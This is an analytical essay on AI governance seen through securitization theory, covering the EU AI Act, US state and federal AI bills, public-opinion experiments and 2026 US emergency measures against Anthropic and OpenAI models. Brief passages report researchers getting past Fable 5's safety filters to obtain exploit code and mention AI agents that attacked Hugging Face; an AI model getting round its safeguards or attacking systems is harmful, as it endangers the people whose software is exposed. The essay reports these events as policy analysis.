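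One part of the Act is closer to risk-based securitization. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models have extra duties because of "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that include making biological weapons easier to develop. They must assess and reduce such risks even if no one has yet tried to misuse the model. A model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold is a safety margin in the table's sense, since it will cover some models that turn out to be harmless.

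Mügge wrote *The securitization of the EU's digital tech regulation* (2023) before the AI Act was final, when it was still unclear how much security concerns would shape it. Other scholars had observed that European governments increasingly pursued security by regulating companies. Mügge argued that security motives were also entering laws that had mainly served commerce and consumers. AI is especially open to this because the same abilities have civilian and military uses. For example, software that recognizes objects can sort parcels or pick targets. If officials treat every doubtful case as a security matter, very little AI falls outside security policy.

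Mügge also asked whether police should have exceptions from a ban on remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Lawmakers banned police from using it live in public places, except for some purposes such as preventing a terrorist attack. They mostly avoided the question of military AI, since the Act does not apply to systems used only for defence or national security. Security concerns therefore shaped the law partly by limiting where it applies, which Mügge's account of how security enters regulation does not quite capture.

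### How an issue leaves security politics

Wæver's preference for desecuritization was part of the reason for developing the theory. Vuori explains in *Securitization Forum* (2015) that the general advice was to treat religious and environmental issues as such, using the methods of each field. For AI, that would mean handling job losses through employment policy, faulty diagnostic software through the rules for medical devices, and voice-cloning fraud through criminal law. The problems would remain and the rules might be strict, but rule-makers could no longer use survival as a reason to avoid explaining their rules.

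Lene Hansen's *Reconstructing desecuritisation* (2012) distinguishes four ways an issue can leave the security agenda. Rivals may get used to each other until the talk of danger fades, as happened during détente. Politicians may settle the underlying dispute. A new threat may replace the old one, or people may stop talking about the issue. Only a settlement clearly returns the issue to public debate. One security concern largely replaced another when Trump revoked Biden's order and the White House turned to winning a race with China. The British institute dropped bias by leaving the subject out.

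Wæver's preference for ordinary politics is easiest to defend where such politics would deal with the problem if security officials stood aside. Vuori points out that the theory serves different purposes in different settings, so a preference that suited the late Cold War needs a new defence when applied to AI. The main doubt is whether parliaments, courts and regulators can act in time.

### Normal technology and the problem of speed

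Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest case for treating AI as an ordinary policy matter in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the slower process in which organizations adopt those products and change how they work. Hospitals and power companies are especially slow to adopt them because mistakes there can be dangerous. They conclude that societies will have time to adjust, and that drastic measures would probably do more harm than good.

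They particularly oppose trying to restrict powerful models to a few organisations. They argue that knowledge of how to build the models spreads anyway, and that a world that relies on a few guarded companies is fragile. They prefer resilience, meaning many separate defences, most of them outside the model. For biological weapons, this would mean relying more on screening DNA orders and detecting outbreaks early than on every model refusing dangerous requests. These are much the same measures as the health official's, proposed without the language of security. The approach in the risk column can therefore also be part of ordinary politics if people can still bargain over it.

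One objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI has become much more capable since they wrote and, as Amodei has reported, has begun to speed up its own development. They can reply that they were describing adoption, which is still slower than invention, and this is a good answer for employment or medicine. It is weaker for attacks, because someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't have to wait for others to adopt AI. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did not depend on wide adoption either. Slow adoption may even make attacks more dangerous, because institutions such as hospitals are also slow to change their defences.

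With most technologies, officials eventually learn what the companies know. Mügge argues that they may never catch up on AI, because it changes so fast that understanding yesterday's systems isn't enough to judge today's. Unlike those who want emergency action, Mügge concludes that a government that can't tell what a technology can do is easy to mislead about its dangers as well as its benefits. Companies may sell it tools it doesn't need or push for superfluous rules. If the government declared an emergency, its officials would still rely on these companies but have less time to check what they were told.

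Ordinary government can also act quickly if legislators prepare for it. In January 2024 the US aviation regulator grounded 171 Boeing airliners the day after a panel blew out of one in flight. It needed no new law or state of emergency because Congress had given it the power long before. This answers part of the objection, since a law that took years to write may take only hours to use. The comparison fails where the harm can't be undone. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so in such cases the power has to apply before release.

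### State laws and the bills in Congress

American states have started to prepare in this way. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish similar frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

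These laws address extreme dangers with tools familiar from banking and food safety. Companies disclose, report and pay fines, and legislators can amend the rules the following year. This is politicization in the Copenhagen School's sense, with some of the vocabulary of risk. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make the same point about the reporting duties in Biden's order, which resemble standard practice for medicines and aircraft. They think a government would probably have to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability.

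Some members of Congress want the government to be able to block dangerous AI models, though their proposals differ in how far they go. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government intervene against a dangerous model, but the bill itself sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

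A power isn't extraordinary just because it is severe. Governments already decide which medicines people may buy, and a company can usually challenge a decision against it in court. If Congress gave a regulator similar authority over AI after hearings and votes, it would replace improvised emergency powers with public rules. Judged by how they would become law, all three bills would bring AI further into ordinary politics.

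However, a law can make an exceptional power permanent, and passing it in the normal way may make that harder to notice. France ended a two-year state of emergency in 2017 after writing several of its powers into ordinary law. In the American bills, the proposed limit on the growth of AI capabilities is the most likely example. It would let officials decide how capable an entire industry may become, and on what evidence, whereas drug regulators judge a finished product. The limit may still be justified if AI is as dangerous as the bills' sponsors fear. Whether it stayed within ordinary politics would depend on details such as an expiry date, published reasons and a right of appeal.

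Such safeguards take time to write, and the institutions that would apply them take time to build. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Amodei's proposed pause between one powerful model and the next is 60 to 90 days, so a developer could go through six or more models before the regulator was ready. Supporters of the draft could shorten the delay for the few powers that have to apply before a model's release and keep the 18 months for the rest.

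## Who has to be persuaded, and whether they are

A security claim about AI tends to have several audiences, which may respond differently, though securitization theorists usually speak of "the audience." The AI bills before Congress need legislators' votes to become law. To work well, they would also need companies to cooperate with inspectors, and foreign governments to agree if rivals are to hold back too.

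### Legal and political audiences

Thierry Balzacq distinguishes formal support, which comes from the body that can authorize a measure, from moral support, such as public approval of a war. Wertman and Kaunert (2022), in *The Audience in Securitization Theory*, object that this distinction doesn't explain why one group's support is essential and another's is not. They define the legal audience as the body that must approve a measure under the state's rules. A political audience has no legal role in approving the measure, but the securitizing actor or the legal audience believes the measure needs its support.

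Two Israeli air strikes show the difference. In 1981 Prime Minister Menachem Begin had an Iraqi nuclear reactor destroyed without telling the US government in advance. In 2007 Prime Minister Ehud Olmert ordered a similar attack on a Syrian reactor, but he thought Washington had to support it or at least not object. The US government was therefore a political audience for Olmert but not for Begin. A legal audience can also make its approval depend on another audience. In 1967 the Israeli cabinet agreed that Egypt's army threatened the state's existence, but it would not approve a first strike without American support. A legislature might similarly agree that AI is dangerous but approve limits only if other countries adopt them.

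Wertman and Kaunert count an audience as supportive if it doesn't object. This standard is realistic, since few voters write to their government about chip exports, but it makes agreement hard to distinguish from ignorance or fear.

Mark Salter sorts audiences into elite, technocratic, scientific and popular settings, each with its own way of persuading people. He applied this to Total Information Awareness, an American programme to search huge collections of records for signs of terrorism. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, the Pentagon's research agency and a review committee supported it, but the Senate rejected it in 2003. Salter concludes that the securitizing move failed because the programme's supporters did not persuade every relevant audience. He treats the Senate as the popular setting, but its control over funding probably explains the result better than its closeness to voters.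 The failure was also incomplete. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported that parts of the programme had continued at the National Security Agency under other names.

### Whose agreement each measure needs

The table applies these ideas to five measures that the US government might take on AI.

| Measure | Who must formally agree | Whose cooperation it also needs |
|---|---|---|
| More military spending on AI | Congress | Companies willing to sell to the military |
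| Limits on exporting AI chips | Officials using powers that Congress has already granted | Allies that make chips or chipmaking machines |
| Government approval before a model's release | Congress and the president, through a new law | Companies that give testers access |
| A treaty limiting AI development | The president and two-thirds of the senators voting | Rival governments and the companies under them |
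| Covert sabotage of a rival's AI project | The president, who usually has to inform some members of Congress | Intelligence agencies and perhaps allies |

The last column includes groups that don't fit Wertman and Kaunert's definition of a political audience very well. When the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies made some of the machines China needed to produce its own. Those countries' cooperation mattered because they could have supplied what the United States was withholding, whether or not the US government wanted their moral support. Both countries introduced their own controls in 2023.

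Companies may accept a security claim but reject the measures that officials want to base on it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) examines AI companies' responses to the US government's request for advice on its AI Action Plan, and finds that the companies had thoroughly adopted the language of national security. Amazon agreed that AI was a security matter and used this to argue for fewer restrictions, writing that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve the country's security. Anthropic has also warned of AI's dangers, but it publicly clashed with the Pentagon over the limits it wanted on military uses of its systems. Researchers therefore need to ask separately whether an audience accepts the threat and whether it accepts the proposed response.

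Voters don't appear in the table because none of these measures needs their direct approval. They matter because they elect the people who decide, and because politicians try to guess what they will tolerate. Schiff's *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* compared the issues that the American public and federal policymakers raised about AI over time. Public attention to AI tended to come before policymakers' attention, but only when the discussion was about economics. The public had no special influence on how much attention policymakers paid to AI's ethical implications. This pattern suggests that policymakers respond selectively to what the public says, but it doesn't prove that the public caused the change, since the same news could have reached politicians later.

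### Degrees of success

Because there are so many audiences, whether securitization succeeded rarely has a yes-or-no answer. Karyotis, Paterson and Judge (2025) propose five grades, which Vuori lists as overwhelming failure, precarious success, conflicted success, durable success and overwhelming success. They also distinguish political from programmatic success. In public policy research, a programme succeeds politically if it helps the government's standing, and programmatically if it does what it was meant to do. *Understanding Securitisation Success* (2023), an earlier conference abstract of their study, separates success in making something a security issue from the effects on the people involved.

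The grades help describe the case of TikTok, a video app that uses AI to choose what people watch, because "conflicted success" fits it better than either "success" or "failure". In 2024 Congress accepted both the security claim and a severe measure when it passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban in the United States. But a third of American adults reported using TikTok despite security warnings, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, and President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcing the law during 2025.

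However, only one of the scale's five grades is a failure, so a claim that a few officials accept and everyone else ignores could be graded a "precarious success". Grading each audience separately would reduce this problem by showing who had accepted the claim.

### Experiments on how to describe AI

Experiments are better than surveys at showing whether a message changes people's minds. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an early test in which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told respondents that analysts believed a US–China AI arms race was beginning. Some respondents then read one of three short news articles. One quoted a national security official and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. Another quoted Elon Musk warning that the race could lead to a catastrophic war. The third also warned of such a war, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI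 for the good of all people. The survey, published in 2019, had 2,000 participants, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that housed GovAI.

Respondents on average weakly agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. They also weakly agreed that it should cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages. Support for one policy was almost uncorrelated with support for the other (-0.05). The nationalist article hardly changed anyone's views. Only the Musk article had a clear effect. GovAI reports that it reduced agreement with military investment by 27%, although a percentage is hard to interpret on an agreement scale.

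This is weak evidence that appeals to humanity work better than appeals to the nation. The Hawking article gave a similar warning without a similar effect, so Musk's name or the exact wording may have mattered. The result may also be chance, since the researchers compared three articles on two questions. All the respondents, including those who saw no article, had also read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment compared ways of talking about a race they had been encouraged to take for granted.

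Legislators are a more important audience for most AI measures. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in the United States. The emails contained a story, expert information, or only a description of the organization, and emphasized either technological competition or ethics. Schiff and Schiff recorded who clicked on links, registered for a webinar or attended it. Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Emails emphasizing competition drew as much engagement as those emphasizing ethics.

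The Schiffs observed real behaviour instead of asking legislators what they would do, which is an advantage. But a click shows interest, not agreement, and a member of staff may have made it. The competition message was also mainly about the economy, and state legislators don't run foreign policy. The experiment took place in late 2021, according to The Living Library, about a year before ChatGPT came out. It shows that talk of competition was not especially effective at getting legislators' attention at that time, but it can't show how members of Congress would respond now to a claim that Chinese AI threatens the country's survival.

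Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that warnings like the 2023 extinction statement draw attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 from Britain and the rest from the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, except for a control group, which read none.

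The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation. In the second experiment, people who had read them expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest experiment. Across all groups in that experiment, people considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

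This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but it doesn't show the effect of years of such headlines or how governments divide their staff and budgets. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), similarly notes that the result leaves open how existential risk narratives affect funding and regulators' attention. A minister might drop work on biased hiring systems even if voters remained just as worried about them.

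A newer study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asked people in seven countries, including the United States and China, to judge different combinations of rules. It did not test security messages. People tended to prefer safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules was modest for AI in workplaces and policing but stronger for military AI. This is some evidence that people don't think of military AI mainly as a contest between nations, since people who did might be expected to want national control. But international rules are easier to prefer when people aren't told what their country would have to give up.

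### Worry is not consent

Americans are worried about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll in September 2026, 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Our World in Data included the figure in a November comparison of five surveys, all of which found more Americans negative than positive about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said too slowly.

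Many of the same people want their country to lead in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 adults, reports that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, and another 34% considered it somewhat important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to give one of the top two answers (54% against 34%), and people aged 65 or over were more than twice as likely to do so as people under 30. If the Pew and AP-NORC samples are comparable, at least four in ten Americans think both that AI is developing too fast and that American leadership is at least somewhat important. This resembles Zhang and Dafoe's finding that people did not treat cooperation and military investment as opposites. Politicians can therefore cite public support for either the national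 or the humanity frame, depending on which survey question they quote.

None of these questions tests whether people would consent to exceptional measures. A person can be very concerned about AI and still want Congress to deal with it through hearings and ordinary laws. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want companies to slow down voluntarily. Being "somewhat concerned" about human survival doesn't mean giving the danger priority over everything else, as accepting a securitizing claim would require. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation, but regulation is ordinary policy. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of 9,000 people in nine countries, is about support for military uses of AI, from logistics to autonomous weapons, rather than support for emergency powers over AI.

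To measure consent, a pollster would have to name a specific power and the rule it would override. For example, a survey might ask whether the president should be able to order a company to withdraw an AI model without showing a court the evidence. It could tell half the respondents that the order would expire after 30 days, and offer all of them the alternative of a regulator whose decisions companies could appeal. Pollsters did something similar after the September 2001 attacks, when they asked Americans whether people would have to give up some civil liberties to curb terrorism.

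So far, the claim that AI endangers humanity has succeeded more with the American public than with Congress. By early December, no bill letting the government block dangerous models had become law. On the five-grade scale, the claim's success with the public looks precarious, because nobody knows how much of the concern would remain after a debate about specific government powers.

### When people can't check the claim

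In *High vs. Low AGI*, Antonio Max argues that audiences accept security claims more readily when they have no direct experience to check them against. Max draws on construal-level theory from psychology, which holds that people think about distant things in abstract terms and nearby things in concrete detail. Engineers can compare a warning about commercial AI with the models they use, but hardly anyone has used a rival army's secret AI, so claims about it meet less resistance.

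Max adds that success also depends on whether AI becomes capable enough to make the threat plausible, whether security agencies control access to information, and whether the country already sees another country as a rival. Control over information is the most troubling of these, because a government that classifies an AI programme stops people from checking its claims, which makes it easier to persuade them of the danger.

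Max offers this as a theory to be tested, and the available evidence is mixed. In the Pew survey, 36% of both AI chatbot users and non-users thought China was ahead of the United States in AI, though non-users were more likely to be unsure (38% against 28%). If inexperience made people more receptive to the idea of a Chinese lead, we would expect more non-users than users to believe in one. But this is a weak test, because people learn little about Chinese AI from using an American chatbot, and they can believe that China is ahead without feeling threatened by it.

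The popularity of Chinese apps fits the theory better. RAND reports that the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's stores after its release in January 2025, although RAND's survey suggests that Americans care strongly about staying ahead of China. Using the app may have made the warnings less convincing, or people may have believed the warnings but decided that their own risk was small.

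The theory's clearest difficulty is that many of the people who warn most urgently about AI build it. The AI company employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter may not be typical of their colleagues, but familiarity did not make them dismiss the danger. Experience probably helps people reject claims that don't match what they see and accept claims that do. The Schiffs' experiment is also a reason for caution about the effects of inexperience. Legislators from states with less experience of AI policy engaged more with the emails, whether these offered a story or expert information, so they may simply have wanted to learn.

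A better test would randomly assign some people to use an AI system for several weeks, then show everyone the same security claims about it. Some claims should be accurate and others exaggerated, since the important question is whether experience helps people tell them apart.

### Acting without the public

Officials sometimes take an exceptional measure that the public opposes or has never heard of. If the public was the audience, securitization has failed and the officials are relying on their power alone. Wertman and Kaunert would say that the public did not have to be the audience. They point out that governments often keep military decisions secret while carrying them out, and persuade only the people whose approval they need.

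Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or ordinary emergency measures*, goes further and removes the audience from the test. In her account, securitization succeeds when the actor, or someone following the actor's instructions, takes action that the actor justifies by the threat it has declared. Wertman and Kaunert quote an earlier article in which Floyd argues that the idea of an audience reflects Wæver's view of how security politics ought to work, not observation of how it does. Her test is easier to apply because actions are easier to observe than acceptance. But it would count a measure as equally successful whether a frightened legislature welcomed it or a minister imposed it against everyone's wishes, which leaves out the political difference between the two cases.

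Wertman and Kaunert's answer is more useful for AI, but it could make failure almost impossible to find. If a researcher defines the audience as whoever agreed, every measure that goes ahead will seem to have had the acceptance it needed. The researcher can avoid this by identifying the legal audience from the rules before looking at the outcome, and the political audience from what officials said or wrote before they acted.

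Even then, the legal audience may have given its approval long ago for a different purpose. President Biden based his reporting rule for AI developers on a Korean War law. When Congress passed that law, it accepted that the government needed such powers in wartime, but it did not accept any claim about AI. Because officials can use an old law without persuading current legislators, the rule is poor evidence that legislators regard AI as a threat to survival.

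The public can also become an audience later. For years after 2001, the US government secretly collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, with the knowledge of a special court and some members of Congress. Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, and public objections helped lead Congress to end bulk collection of this kind in 2015. In 2012, before the public knew about the programme, a researcher with access to the secret records might have called it a durable success because the people who had to approve it kept doing so. A secret AI programme could likewise begin with the agreement of a few officials and a company, but need the support of Congress and the public once an employee revealed it.

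## Emergency powers and exceptional measures in the United States

An American president can declare a national emergency by signing a document. Dozens are in force, and the oldest, over Iran, dates from 1979. The word "emergency" in a legal text therefore does not reliably show whether a measure is extraordinary. It is more useful to ask which ordinary rule the measure bypasses, under what legal power, for how long, and who can review it. The table answers the last three questions for six measures on AI. The first needs more explanation because officials rarely announce that they are bypassing a rule.

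| Measure | Legal power | How long | Who can review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls, October 2022 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | No end date | Congress; courts on narrow grounds |
| Limits on investment in Chinese technology, August 2023 | International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | A year at a time, renewable | Courts; Congress, subject to a veto |
| Reporting by AI developers, October 2023 | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Until January 2025 | Courts and Congress |
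| Supply-chain designation of Anthropic, March 2026 | Two laws on government purchasing | No end date | Courts, which have disagreed |
| Withdrawal of two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | 18 days | Congress; courts on narrow grounds |
| Limited first release of GPT-5.6, June 2026 | None invoked | 13 days | Hardly anyone, because there was no formal order |

### Chips

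In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, put the rules into force within days and took comments afterwards. Most agencies have to publish a proposal and consider objections before a rule takes effect, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempted export controls from that procedure and from most court review. The chip controls are severe, but BIS published them openly and used an exemption that Congress had deliberately given it.

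The Biden administration tightened the controls in October 2023, after Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the limits. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In April it had stopped Nvidia from selling a weaker chip, the H20, to China, but in August it agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. These payments are harder to reconcile with ordinary rules than the controls, because the 2018 Act does not allow the government to charge a fee for considering an export licence.

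Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting chips in other countries. Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, reports an estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November, three days after its release, with comments open until January. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give companies from China and certain other countries more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design. Chips already installed abroad can also come under the rule if the data centre later takes on such customers.

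Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 countries that already needed licences for advanced chips, and the rule adds five more. But BIS also used the rule to formally rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, including its licence requirement for the weights of the most advanced models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model.

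### An emergency over investment

In August 2023 President Biden declared a national emergency over American investment in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum technology, out of concern that the money and accompanying expertise could help China's military. The order limited Americans' ordinary freedom to invest abroad where sanctions do not forbid it. But officials did not treat the danger as urgent. The Treasury consulted the public twice, and its rules took effect only in January 2025, nearly 17 months after the declaration. The rules ban some investments and require investors to report others.

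For years, members of Congress had proposed screening such investments without passing a law, and the emergency declaration mainly filled that gap. Congress then passed its own version in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. The statute covers more technologies, including hypersonic systems, and more countries, including Russia and Iran. Legislators have taken responsibility for a policy that had rested on the president's declaration, which brings it closer to ordinary politics, but they have also removed the need to renew the restrictions every year.

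### Reporting under a Korean War law

Biden based the reporting rule in his October 2023 order on the Defense Production Act. The Act is best known for letting a president make factories fill government orders first, but Biden used only its power to demand information about industries that matter to national defence. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about any training run that used more than 10^26 computing operations, how they protected the model's weights from theft, and how the model did in safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release anything.

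Congress normally decides what companies must disclose. Critics doubted that a law about defence production could cover chatbots for the general public, while supporters could reply that the armed forces would come to depend on the same models. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By then, no court had settled whether the law applied, and the Commerce Department had proposed requiring quarterly reports but had not finished the rule. The measure used an old law in a new way, but it required only information and lasted less than 15 months.

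### The voluntary framework of June 2026

Trump returned to office promising to free AI companies from such requirements. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and the administration began working on a response, which became Executive Order 14409 of 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order tasks several agencies with developing a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

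Taking part is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part of it authorizes mandatory licensing or approval before release. A Just Security analysis published that month argued that Trump could not lawfully have required permits without a statute to rely on, and that the courts would have stopped any attempt. The order names no such statute, but the Commerce Department identified one ten days later. By the test above, the order bypassed no rule.

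### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations for defensive work, while Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that block dangerous requests. Amazon researchers then found a way past the filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

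On Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any foreign national to access either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees and, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), people defending computer networks in partner countries. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* says the company reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger.

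BIS calls this kind of order an "is informed" letter. The letter tells a single company that it now needs a licence, and BIS doesn't have to publish the letter or ask for comments. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had used such letters to block chip sales to China but had never enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other covers items that might reach the military intelligence services of listed countries such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners of every nationality. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although BIS had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software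 remotely was not one. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

Rozenshtein still thinks the legal basis was at least plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop controlled items, and a model's answers might include instructions for a cyberweapon. The Commerce Department could also argue that giving access to a model amounts to handing over the technology, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the same rules do not count it as an export when a foreigner in the United States receives a finished program, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The essay judges that Trump would have had an even weaker case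 under emergency economic powers, because the emergency law protects the exchange of "informational materials". In this case, an ordinary statute gave officials more latitude than a declared emergency would have.

No court ruled on the dispute. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that a legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June but dropped the case once it regained access. Lutnick had withdrawn the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let trusted American organizations use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign staff and Anthropic's. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the department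 reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

This is the clearest extraordinary measure of the six. Officials applied an existing power to something they had long said it did not cover, gave the public no reasons, and withdrew the order before a judge could rule on it. The order lasted only 18 days, but nothing prevents officials from using the power this way again.

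### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release* (2026), two White House offices raised concerns, and the government asked the company to begin with a small group of customers whom officials would approve case by case. The administration reportedly thought this would let intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments could use the model. OpenAI agreed, but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders. After more government testing, OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July.

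The participants disagreed about whether government approval was involved. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". Yet a week earlier Lutnick had said his department worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (quoted in CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

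Several critics think the June order's framework is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that it works as an involuntary system of preapproval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) makes the same criticism from the political left. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) repeated it in October, when the framework was still unpublished. These critics argue that OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor.

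That is a reasonable inference, but it depends on what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused, which nobody outside the government knows. If they would have accepted a refusal, OpenAI made a cautious business decision and nobody broke a rule. If they would have sent a second letter, the government was licensing AI models less than four weeks after the president had disclaimed any such system. Either way, a request gives a customer or competitor very little to challenge in court, which made this measure the hardest to review even though it had the least legal force.

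### Anthropic and the Pentagon

By June, the administration and Anthropic had been fighting for months. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. In March, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label usually reserved for foreign adversaries, according to the Atlantic Council. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department kept an agreement with Anthropic to test the company's models before release.

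The government can ordinarily buy from someone else when it dislikes a supplier's terms. The supply chain risk designation goes further, because it treats the supplier as a danger and can keep its products out of other contractors' work for the Pentagon. Rozenshtein called it "legally dubious" in June. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. The upheld designation was still in force in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

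Both rulings can stand for now because they concern different laws, but they describe the Pentagon's motives very differently. The California court saw the measure as punishment, while the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Every developer that updates its own models has this ability, so the argument could also apply to companies that have never quarrelled with the Pentagon. Unlike the June withdrawal, this measure has had a full hearing in court, although such review does not always stop an extraordinary measure.

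### Did security talk cause the measures?

Officials who call AI a threat and then restrict it might have restricted it anyway. As with Leicht's self-fulfilling predictions, timing and officials' private records could help show whether the framing contributed to the restrictions. The best evidence that it did would be a technology with similar capabilities that nobody had presented as a threat and the government had not restricted.

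Public reasons are weak evidence of motive here because the law requires them. Lutnick could use the power over emerging technologies only by calling the models essential to national security.

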